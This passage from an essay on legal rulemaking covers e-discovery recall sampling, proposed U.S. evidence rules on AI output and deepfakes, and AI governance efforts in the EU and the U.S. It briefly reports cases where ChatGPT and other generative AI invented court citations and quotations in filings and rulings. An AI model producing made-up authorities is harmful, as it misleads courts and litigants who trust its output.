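Recall depends on how many relevant e-mails are among the 940,000 that the software rejected. Nobody will read all of those, so the lawyers read a random sample of 2,000 and find that 20, or 1 per cent, are relevant. If that rate holds for all the rejected e-mails, about 9,400 of them are relevant. The company has already found 40,000 relevant e-mails, so the collection has about 49,400 in all, and recall is about 81 per cent.

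Another random sample of 2,000 e-mails might have contained 14 relevant ones, or 27. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, finding 20 relevant e-mails is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 0.61 and 1.54 per cent.

| Relevant share of the rejected pile | Relevant e-mails missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61% (low end) | 5,800 | 87% |
| 1.00% (estimate) | 9,400 | 81% |
| 1.54% (high end) | 14,500 | 73% |

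Lawyers often treat a recall of 75 to 80 per cent as adequate, so this review probably meets that standard, though it might not. Reading 8,000 rejected e-mails instead of 2,000, and again finding 1 per cent of them relevant, would narrow the range for recall to between 77 and 84 per cent. At $5 an e-mail, the check would cost $40,000 instead of $10,000.

Court-approved plans can make such a check sound more exact than it is. In a 2015 case between two mining companies, the parties agreed to use samples with a margin of error of two percentage points. Their formula requires 2,395 documents from a collection of one million and 2,399 from the three million in *Da Silva Moore*, so the size of the collection hardly matters. But the margin applies to the share of documents that are relevant, not to recall. The manufacturer's sample measures that share to within about half a point, but recall only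 to within six or eight points.

The calculation also assumes that the lawyers labelled the sample correctly. If they missed a third of the relevant e-mails in the sample, it actually contained 30, and recall falls to 74 per cent.

### Who chooses the method

In *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al*, Peck (2015) wrote that it was now "black letter law" that a party may use the software to review its own documents if it wants to, citing decisions from Arkansas, Nebraska, Tennessee and elsewhere. He warned judges not to hold the software to a higher standard than keywords or manual review, because parties would avoid it if arguing about it cost more than it saved. Judges still disagreed about whether a party had to show its opponent the seed set used to train the software. Peck thought this mattered less with continuous active learning, and that an opponent could check the results instead.

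Requesting parties then asked courts to require the technology. Pauline Hyles, a black employee of New York City's finance department, said that the city had demoted her and given her job to a white man. Her lawyers wanted the city to search its documents with machine learning, but the city preferred keywords. Peck (2016), in *Hyles v. City of New York et al*, agreed with her that the software was generally cheaper and better, and said he would have liked the city to use it, but refused to order it. He followed the Sedona Principles, under which the party that holds the documents is best placed to choose how to search them. The city's search only had to be reasonable, even if a better method was available. If Hyles later showed that the city's production was deficient, the city might have to search again.

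A Delaware judge was less restrained and in 2012, without being asked, told both sides in a business dispute to use the software or explain why not. Only the defendant ended up using it.

Lawyers were slow to adopt the technology even when they were allowed to use it. Grossman and Cormack called its adoption "remarkably slow" in a 2016 article, quoted in the National Law Review's *Explanation of the Legal Profession's Remarkably Slow Adoption of Predictive Coding*.

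### Review by language models

With large language models, lawyers no longer need to label thousands of examples. They write instructions that describe the case and what counts as relevant, and the model applies them to each document. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 law review article by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, treats this as the older method run with a different model. It recommends that lawyers check the work in the same way, by setting criteria for completion before they start and drawing a random sample at the end. If they have combined several methods, one sample should cover the whole collection.

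Lawyers using the new method usually test their instructions on some documents, look at the mistakes and rewrite the instructions. This creates a new way to get the final check wrong, because the instructions have been fitted to those documents. Lawyers therefore need a fresh sample for that check. The parties in *Rio Tinto* kept a set of documents out of the training for the same reason.

Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2025 magazine article for trial lawyers that reported early studies in which generative AI found over 95 per cent of the relevant documents. That would be a large improvement on the teams of 2009, but such high recall is impressive only if precision is also good.

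Recent court disputes have mostly been about how to check the results. In 2024, in lawsuits over sexual assaults on passengers, a federal judge in California required Uber to disclose its recall but declined to set a minimum. Another order there, in litigation over social media and teenagers, required each party to take reasonable steps to validate its review but did not specify them. In a 2025 New Jersey case about insulin prices, the parties agreed that they had to test the software but disagreed about which documents to test it on. Because these orders concern results rather than how a program works, they should suit language models too. Peck took the same approach in his 2011 article, where he was less interested in the "black box" than in whether it found the right documents.

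### Why judges could manage without a rule

The existing rules already required a reasonable search at a proportionate cost and did not specify a technology. Judges only had to decide whether a new kind of search met that standard, and either side's expert could help by drawing a sample and recalculating recall. By contrast, when a company has recorded over a backup tape, nobody can measure what was on it.

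Judges also had opposing parties who checked each other's claims. The plaintiffs' consultants in *Da Silva Moore* questioned the plan step by step, and MSL, which wanted approval, offered to show them its training documents. This works less well when only one side can pay for consultants. According to Ahmadia and colleagues, a Kansas judge in 2020 awarded $398,001 for lawyers' review in a single case. A person of ordinary means who is worried about such sums may accept whatever recall figure the company reports.

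Perhaps most important, a bad search can usually be run again because the documents still exist. An early ruling that trusted the software too much would have wasted time and money, but it would not have destroyed the evidence. The main exception was the accidental disclosure of privileged e-mail, since an opponent cannot unread it. Judges did need a rule for that, and Congress passed one in 2008. But a search is repeated only if somebody notices that documents are missing. Hyles would have had to show that documents were missing from files she could not see, and nobody has counted the cases in which a poor search went unchallenged.

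A national rule might have persuaded cautious lawyers to use the software sooner. But a rule written in 2012 would probably have required seed sets and rounds of training, and lawyers using continuous active learning or a language model would now need a judge's permission to skip them.

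## AI-generated evidence before the same rulemakers, 2023 to 2026

Software that sorts e-mail only finds evidence, but a party sometimes wants jurors to believe an AI system's own conclusion. In 2023 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules began studying how courts should treat such conclusions. The committee has nine members, five of them judges. Jesse Furman, a trial judge in Manhattan, chairs it, and Daniel Capra, a law professor at Fordham, has been its reporter since 1996.

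The committee saw two problems. Some parties openly offer the output of an AI system, such as a facial recognition match, which may be wrong. Others may present a deepfake, a recording or image fabricated with AI, as real. At an early meeting, computer scientists and academics described the risks to the members. *Deepfakes In Court*, a post on the federal defenders' website, reports that the members struggled over whether to write rules at all and asked the supporters of one proposal to rework it. By November 2024 they had agreed to draft a rule on each problem, according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024).

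### The gap beside Rule 702

Evidence Rule 702 governs expert witnesses. The party calling an expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not will help the jurors, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. Many judges had been leaving these questions to jurors, so the rulemakers added that standard of proof to the rule's text in 2023.

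Suppose the farmer in the weedkiller case has a neighbour photograph the ruined wheat with a drone and run the photographs through a program, which attributes the damage to the weedkiller and not to drought. If an agronomist relies on the program in court, Rule 702 applies, and the manufacturer can insist on proof that the program works. But the farmer might instead call the neighbour, who has no opinion about wheat and does not know how the program reached its answer, so Rule 702 does not clearly apply. The farmer might not even need the neighbour to testify, because Rule 902(13) lets a party authenticate computer output with a written certificate, which shows that the output is what it appears to be but not that it is right.

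The ban on hearsay, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what someone else told them, also does little to address AI-generated evidence. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reasoned in its May report that the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

### Rule 707 as published

On 2 May 2025 the committee voted to seek comment on a new Rule 707, and the Standing Committee published it that August. Under the draft, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The draft exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments". In the farmer's case, the judge would have to assess the program's output as if it were the agronomist's testimony.

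The committee chose a separate rule because it had amended Rule 702 only two years earlier, and because Rule 702 covers every kind of expert, so a passage about machines would not have fit there. It published the draft before deciding whether any rule was necessary, hoping the comments would help it decide.

### Hearings and objections

The committee held hearings on 15 and 29 January 2026. *Judiciary AI Rule Draws Fire As Judges Get Deepfakes Survey* (Overley, 2026) reported "extensive concerns" at the first. The committee received 59 written comments by the 16 February deadline, far fewer than the 2,345 on the 2015 amendments. Three commenters supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) put the total above 70 in the agenda for its May meeting, presumably because some comments came in late.

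Some critics thought the rule would backfire. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which had backed the companies' side in the debate over lost data, applauded the goal but argued that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. A rule that sets conditions for admitting AI output without an expert can look like permission to do without one. The committee replied in its draft Committee Note that it did not mean to encourage this, and that a party ordinarily could not meet the conditions without an expert. But a lawyer with a weak case and no money for an expert might still try.

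Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, since it could cover faxes, e-mails and data copied from a phone. Others could not tell which scientific instruments counted as "simple."

A more basic objection was that Rule 702 describes how people reason. In written testimony to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) for the first hearing, one critic argued that the committee should define its own standards for machine opinions, instead of leaving each reader to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit algorithms. Capra replied that experts will often testify about AI output themselves. With separate standards, a judge would have to apply one to the expert and another to the output on which the expert relied.

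Commenters also disagreed about timing. Some saw no problem yet and wanted to wait, much as the lawyers at Brooklyn had advised the civil rules committee in 2000. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* endorses the rule on the ground that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony.

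Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, has since proposed a different remedy. His abstract, reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator, testimony that no evidence rule squarely prevents. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that judges could use the existing exceptions to decide which statements to admit. The committee's objection about cross-examination has some force against this proposal, but courts already admit many hearsay statements by people who never appear, when the circumstances make those statements trustworthy.

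### The redraft of May 2026

On 7 May 2026 Capra gave the committee three new versions of Rule 707, which differed mainly in how strictly they required an expert. The members preferred the middle one.

| | Published in August 2025 | Redraft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated evidence" | A "product of artificial intelligence" |
| Exception | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that a judge may accept without proof because nobody can reasonably dispute them |
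| Reliability test | Cross-reference to Rule 702 | The same four requirements, written out |
| Expert | Not required | Ordinarily required, to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced the output |
| Notice to the other side | Left to the Committee Note | Required by the rule |
| Definition of AI | None | Copied from a federal statute of 2020 |

Under the redraft, the expert's job is to convince the judge that the output is reliable. Once the judge admits the output, the party could present it to jurors without the expert. In "exceptional circumstances," the judge could accept other proof of reliability, such as validation studies showing a low error rate.

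The draft Note lists factors for judges to consider, including whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone independent of the developer has tested the system, and whether the opponent can access it. Testing the farmer's program only on maize, for example, would not show that it works on wheat. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the evidence, though an expert may overcome this by describing how the developers trained the system and proving that it rarely errs. The committee also suggested warning jurors not to assume that something is reliable because a machine produced it.

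The definition of AI may cause trouble because it covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives that people set, make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". Read literally, that includes a thermostat. The rule would apply only to output that would be expert testimony if it came from a person, which excludes most such cases, but lawyers could still argue about whether a breath test or an old statistical program is AI.

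The members agreed that the changes were large enough to need a second round of public comment, but they decided not to start one. Instead they followed a suggestion from Judge James Dever, who chairs the Standing Committee, to first show the text to specialists in technology and law at their autumn meeting.

### Rule 901(c) and deepfakes

Deepfakes raise the question of whether evidence is genuine. Under Rule 901, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that an item is what the party says it is. For example, the farmer might offer a recording of a telephone call in which the sales manager seems to admit that the company knew about the danger to wheat. Testimony from a former colleague who recognises the manager's voice would be enough to get the recording to the jury, even if the manufacturer had good reason to think it was AI-generated.

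Draft Rule 901(c) would change this in two steps. First, the manufacturer would have to present evidence, not just an allegation, from which a reasonable person could find that someone had fabricated the recording with generative AI. It might show that the telephone company has no record of the call and that the farmer cannot produce the original file. The farmer would then have to persuade the judge that the recording is more likely than not authentic. The colleague's testimony would not ordinarily be enough, because a good imitation can fool someone who knows the voice well. If the judge admitted the recording, the manufacturer could still tell jurors that it was fake.

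The committee had most of this by the spring of 2025 but decided not to publish it. UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* explains that the members saw less need for comments on this draft and wanted a rule they could bring into force quickly if problems arose. Few courts had yet faced a deepfake. But holding a draft in reserve saves only the drafting time, because the later steps would still take about 28 months.

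By May 2026 the committee had discussed deepfakes at six meetings and was still divided. Furman thought deepfakes differed from older forgeries because they are easy to make and hard to detect, and because jurors find it difficult to disregard a recording of someone doing something. Capra described two cases that the draft would have changed. A New York appeals court had excluded a video as an insufficiently authenticated deepfake, and a dissenting judge complained that the majority was making parties prove their evidence was not fake. A federal court in Virginia had accepted a witness's word that a video was authentic despite a credible challenge.

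Other members replied that judges had long experience with forgeries, and that presenting a deepfake as real evidence is a crime. One member wanted to wait for real examples. Elizabeth Shapiro, who represented the Department of Justice, thought the rule would encourage claims of fabrication and force prosecutors to hire experts routinely. She also asked how anyone could make the first showing if deepfakes were completely undetectable. Furman worried that a defendant might make it too easily, by swearing that he was not the person in the video. Both could be right, because someone who was supposedly present can deny it under oath, but a company or a dead person's family often has nobody who can.

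A judge may also be no better than a juror at spotting a fake. Capra argued that judges would learn from seeing many cases. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier question the existing rules' premise that the people who decide authenticity can tell genuine media from synthetic (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion*, 2026). If they cannot, the higher standard would help mainly by making parties produce other evidence, such as the phone that made the recording.

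The committee put off the decision for a year. In June, Furman disclosed that an AI video on social media showed him as a maniacal Nazi who had sentenced an executive to prison for being a Republican, according to Law360's *Deepfake Mocks Judge Spearheading Judiciary Deepfake Rule*.

### What the judges reported

At the November 2025 meeting, several judges wanted to know how common deepfakes were before proposing anything, and Furman suggested a survey, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Panel Debates AI, Deepfakes as Shutdown Continues*. In January the Federal Judicial Center wrote to every federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judge, and to the judges of two specialised courts. It received 931 replies, a response rate of 45 per cent.

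Only 15 judges, or 1.6 per cent, said that a party had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, and most of them had seen this once. Among the judges who had never seen such a challenge, 82 per cent said they would require some initial showing before considering one, and a narrow majority thought the rules should address deepfake claims.

The low number is good evidence that federal judges rarely hear these disputes, but weak evidence of how many fakes reach court, because judges can only report challenges that somebody made. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, traces one reply to a Texas case in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to another person's indictment. The government later dropped the charges without explanation, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced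 the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that the informant used generative AI. State courts may see more fabricated evidence because they handle family disputes, which a Virginia judge cited by Brinsa called a hotbed for fabricated images.

The 82 per cent figure suggests that judges could manage the first step of Rule 901(c) without an amendment. The second step would be harder without one, because the existing rule sets the lower standard of proof and requires judges to leave the rest to the jury.

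### Boston, October 2026

The committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026 and began with a panel on deepfakes. It was still asking whether either rule was necessary, as *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* shows. That document comes from Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a group of corporate and defence lawyers that follows the rules committees closely.

According to Brinsa, Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, did not believe that a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. Each company marks its output with its own system, so there is no universal way to check an image. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, told the committee that people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media. Anderson and Norder both work on labelling AI content and know the subject well, but their employers would gain if courts came to rely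 on company labels. The panel also included academic specialists and a scientist from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but news coverage concentrated on the companies' warning.

Capra had revised Rule 901(c) in September. The new version made an exception for fakes that a party openly presents as fakes, which addressed a concern Shapiro had raised about prosecutions over AI-generated images of child abuse. Capra also proposed listing in the Note the kinds of facts that could support a challenge, such as missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, the lack of an original file and gaps in the record of who had held the file. Brinsa counts eight items and observes that at most two concern anything a person could see or hear in the recording. The others concern the file's history and the circumstances around it. That would favour whoever keeps good records. The manufacturer's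 computer department can probably account for every file on a company phone, while a farmer who forwarded a recording and then replaced the phone may be unable to.

The meeting does not seem to have brought either rule closer to adoption. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that worries about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the definition of AI have bogged down the project, and that officials are "inching toward mothballing" it.

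The delay has already pushed back the dates when the rules could take effect. In May, Furman told the committee that Rule 901(c) could not take effect before 1 December 2028, even if it were published for comment that summer. The Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure's *Summary of the Report* (2026) leaves both AI rules out of the proposals for publication in August 2026 and lists them as matters under continued consideration. The next ordinary opportunity to publish them is August 2027.

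| If the Standing Committee published the text in | and the later steps went smoothly, it would take effect on |
|---|---|
| August 2025 (Rule 707, had the committee approved it in May 2026) | 1 December 2027 |
| August 2026 (neither rule) | 1 December 2028 |
| August 2027 | 1 December 2029 |

A shortened comment period, like the one for the electronic filing rule, might save a year. But the rulemakers are unlikely to hurry Rule 707, because 54 of the 59 comments received by the deadline opposed it or asked for changes. At the ordinary pace, the rule delay would be at least six years, measured from the committee's first discussions.

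### Invented citations and orders about AI in filings

Meanwhile, judges have had to deal with AI in lawyers' filings. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers for an injured airline passenger cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Judge Kevin Castel in Manhattan fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they stood by the decisions after the airline's lawyers and the court could not find them. He did not need a new rule, because under Civil Rule 11 anyone who signs a filing vouches for its legal arguments after a reasonable inquiry.

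A few weeks earlier Judge Brantley Starr in Dallas had issued a standing order, which applies to every case before the judge who issues it. Lawyers had to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked any AI-drafted text against a traditional legal source. Other judges then issued their own orders, some requiring lawyers to disclose any use of AI. A standing order takes effect as soon as the judge signs it, but a lawyer with cases before ten judges may have to follow ten sets of instructions, much as lawyers did with local rules on electronic discovery.

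Some courts decided against such orders. In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that reviews Starr's rulings, proposed requiring a similar certificate from everyone who filed papers there. Most of the lawyers who commented opposed it, many because they were already responsible for checking their citations. The court dropped the proposal in June 2024.

The fines did not stop lawyers from citing invented cases. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco in Alabama removed three lawyers from a prisoner's case for invented citations, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar, reasoning that fines and embarrassment were evidently not enough. According to Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026), sanctions were mounting by July 2026 and many judges were setting guidelines for their own courtrooms. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause*,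 an update for lawyers in eastern Virginia, advises them to expect sanctions for "ghost citations" and to raise AI issues early in a case.

Invented citations suit this kind of case-by-case enforcement because an opponent can look up a decision in a minute, and if it does not exist there is little to argue about. No similar lookup can show whether a recording of a telephone call is genuine.

Judges have made the same mistake. Federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings that contained made-up quotations and misstated outcomes, and a Georgia appeals court overturned a divorce decree because the trial judge's order relied on nonexistent cases, according to ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that the New Jersey judge, Julien Neals, blamed an intern and banned generative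 AI from his chambers after the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee asked for an explanation. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge who helped write voluntary guidelines for other judges, told the ABA Journal that these errors are worse than a lawyer's because "when judges do it, it becomes the law."

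## How expert bodies are writing rules for AI capabilities

The evidence rules apply to AI only when someone brings it into court. Other bodies are writing rules for the systems themselves that cover what a developer must test before release and whom it must tell when something goes wrong. A European committee is writing technical standards under the EU's AI law. Independent experts have drafted a code for companies that build the largest models, and an international panel of scientists reports to governments on what AI can do. In the United States, six companies signed commitments at the White House and are now working out the details.

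| Process | What it produces | Legal force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| European standards committee (JTC 21) | Technical standards for high-risk AI | Optional, but following them counts as obeying the law | About four years, from the 2023 request to the latest target |
| EU Code of Practice | Commitments for developers of general-purpose models | Optional, but a recognised way to show compliance | Nine months of drafting |
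| International AI Safety Report | A summary of the scientific evidence | None | About fifteen months to the first full edition |
| White House accord | Promises about controls and audits | None | Four months from signing to the first internal standards |

### The European standards committee

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts duties on anyone who sells a "high-risk" AI system, such as software that ranks job applicants. Among other things, the seller must manage the system's risks, train it on suitable data and let people oversee it. The Act states these duties broadly and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which translate legal requirements into technical specifications, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

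Companies don't have to follow a standard under the AI Act. But the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* explains that a system that meets one is presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers, once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard. A company could prove in its own way that its software obeys the Act, but that would probably cost more and be riskier. So in practice, the people who write the standards decide much of what the law requires.

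Those people sit on JTC 21, a committee that two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up in June 2021. Its experts come from companies, universities, charities, and groups representing consumers, workers and small firms. They could start from existing international standards, but the newsletter adamleonsmith notes that these did not cover some of the Act's requirements. It also attributes the delay to the number of standards involved, the committee's limited resources and the need for agreement within an unusually large and varied group.

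The standards were due in August 2025. That April, Euronews (2025) reported that they would not be ready until 2026. In October the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC moved the target to the last quarter of 2026. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* later reported that several standards were not expected until April 2027, and that the Commission was drafting interim guidance in case they came too late.

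To meet the 2026 target, the boards changed the procedure. A draft European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments, and then a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two shortcuts. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups gave final comments. If the enquiry went well, the boards would skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version of the standard.

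That second shortcut disadvantages people outside the committee. A mistake that someone spots during the enquiry may stay in the standard until a new edition appears, while companies build systems around it. The drafts are also confidential, so outsiders get little chance to object earlier. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which is meant to help people follow the work, has to refer readers to their national standards body for details of any draft.

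Several committee members warned that the shortcuts could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reports that several of the key people involved opposed the move. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measure was exceptional and temporary, that the enquiry stayed open to everyone, and that they had to balance consensus against the need to deliver standards on time. This is a fair answer about the enquiry, but an open enquiry is worth less if its comments cannot change the text that companies will use first.

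The choice of who writes the standards also drew a complaint. In the winter of 2024–25, a group preparing a report on AI standardisation questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and the mix of experts in JTC 21, according to a case file of the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions. The standards bodies say that JTC 21 has the widest participation of any European work on AI standards, and they have set up a task group on inclusiveness. Neither point shows how much influence each kind of member has. Most charities, unlike large companies, cannot pay an engineer to attend every meeting for four years.

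The EU eventually postponed the law's high-risk duties to fit the standards' schedule. Most were to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties were due to begin, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The two start dates are now 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. If the last standards arrive in April 2027, companies will have about eight months to apply them before the first duties begin. Until the duties begin, people harmed by a high-risk system will have to rely on other laws.

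### The EU Code of Practice

A different part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Its duties for developers began on 2 August 2025, and a harmonised standard could not be ready by then. Article 56 therefore called for a code of practice. A developer can point to the code to show that it complies until a standard replaces it.

The Commission's AI Office organised the work but did not write the text. It appointed thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics, to lead four working groups. About a thousand participants signed up, including model developers, universities, authors' groups and civil society organisations. Drafting began at the end of September 2024, and the chairs published three drafts and took written comments on each. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. Apart from those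 comments and published research, the chairs relied largely on what the companies chose to tell them about their practices.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. Each company writes its own framework, which defines levels of risk and the safeguards for each, and sends it to the AI Office. The code itself does not set a level of capability at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. The company must also estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level its existing models have reached. This gives the AI Office some warning, though its usefulness depends on how accurate the company's forecast is.

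Signing was optional. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Most other large developers signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Commission said that companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act, and can expect more requests for information.

For the first year, the Commission could not punish breaches of the duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers*, August 2026). The fines are for breaching duties in the Act, so a company cannot avoid them by refusing to sign the code. This puts the code somewhere between a rule and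 a recommendation, much like the Committee Note to a court rule.

The most serious objection came from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which complained in 2025 that model developers had taken part in special workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had far fewer chances to be heard. Article 56 of the Act partly justifies this difference, because it allows the AI Office to invite developers to help draw up a code and gives civil society and academics a supporting role. The chairs could also hardly have written workable safety measures without asking the companies how they test their models. These reasons explain why the companies had better access, but they do not show that it did no harm.

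Civil society groups also objected when the chairs moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks every signatory must assess to an optional list. The chairs had a legal argument, since the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable models, and discrimination also occurs with much simpler software. The critics worried that companies would rarely study risks they were not required to assess.

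The Act directs the AI Office to encourage reviews of the code, particularly as standards emerge. The Office can start a review without new legislation. But the code has no expiry date, and a company that has built its procedures around the current text has little reason to ask for a stricter one.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 commissioned a scientific report on general-purpose AI, like the one governments already had on the climate. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks. He also chaired one of the code's four working groups, so he helped both to summarise the evidence and to turn it into commitments. That overlap probably saved time, but a mistaken judgment could also pass easily from one document to the other.

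The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out on 29 January 2025. Its page on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of the Wikipedia article, lists 96 contributing experts. Governments also appoint representatives. Germany chose Antonio Krüger, head of the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), according to the centre's own notice, *First key update to the AI Safety Report*. The panel works mainly from published research, so if a company has a more capable unreleased model, the panel will normally learn of it only when somebody writes about it.

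The panel synthesises evidence but writes no rules. *First key update* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. This limits the report's direct use, and a minister who dislikes the findings can ignore them. But governments with very different views about regulation can support it. The office behind the International AI Safety Report (2025) lists more than 30 countries and international organisations as backers, including the EU and the United Nations. The panel would probably have lost some of these backers if it had told governments which laws to pass.

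The panel's leaders made the strongest criticism themselves in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, where Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained that a single yearly report could not keep up with changes in the technology and its risks. Their remedy was the Key Update, a shorter document on a few important developments. The first, on capabilities and the risks they bring, appeared on 15 October 2025, eight and a half months after the full report. The second update of the International AI Safety Report (2025), on risk management and technical safeguards, followed on 25 November. The next full edition came out in February 2026.

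The updates take little work to revise because the experts add to the earlier text without reopening all of it. They still depend on other people's research, which takes months to finish and publish. Readers also have to work out which statements in the last full edition a later update has made out of date. Even so, the panel noticed within a year that its timetable was wrong and changed it without asking any legislature for permission.

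### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI, and an executive order issued the same day, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal agencies to use the term.

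The accord asks for four layers of oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including the risk that it hacks other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing independently
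- a committee of independent board members who receive the reports and see that the company fixes what they find

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The promises had no dates until the administration set them through a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members are officials, including Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a study of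 AI risks from the President's science advisers (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies agreed in December that each would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee.

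Oddly, the companies will hire auditors a month before the standards are due. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against standards that others wrote long before. Here the auditor may at first have only the company's own plans to check the controls against, and later will use minimum standards that the company has adopted for itself. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline. Under the four layers, the auditor reports to the board, with no provision for the public to see the result.

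The government has other ways to learn about the models. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Emil Michael, a defence official on the task force, is building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and similar problems. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification. An earlier executive order, from June 2026, told a group led by the National Security Agency to write a framework under which developers would give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls that framework secretive. Secrecy may protect sensitive tests, but it also keeps outside experts from pointing out what the tests miss.

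Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the September meeting as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on internet policy, argued against self-policing. He told the broadcaster NPR that the only way to reduce the harm was "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics" between developers. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relays his comment and supports it with a New York Times report from the day of the signing, which said that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to company e-mails that the newspaper had seen, executives had pressed for faster testing, and internal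 teams and controls are weakest when a company is in a hurry.

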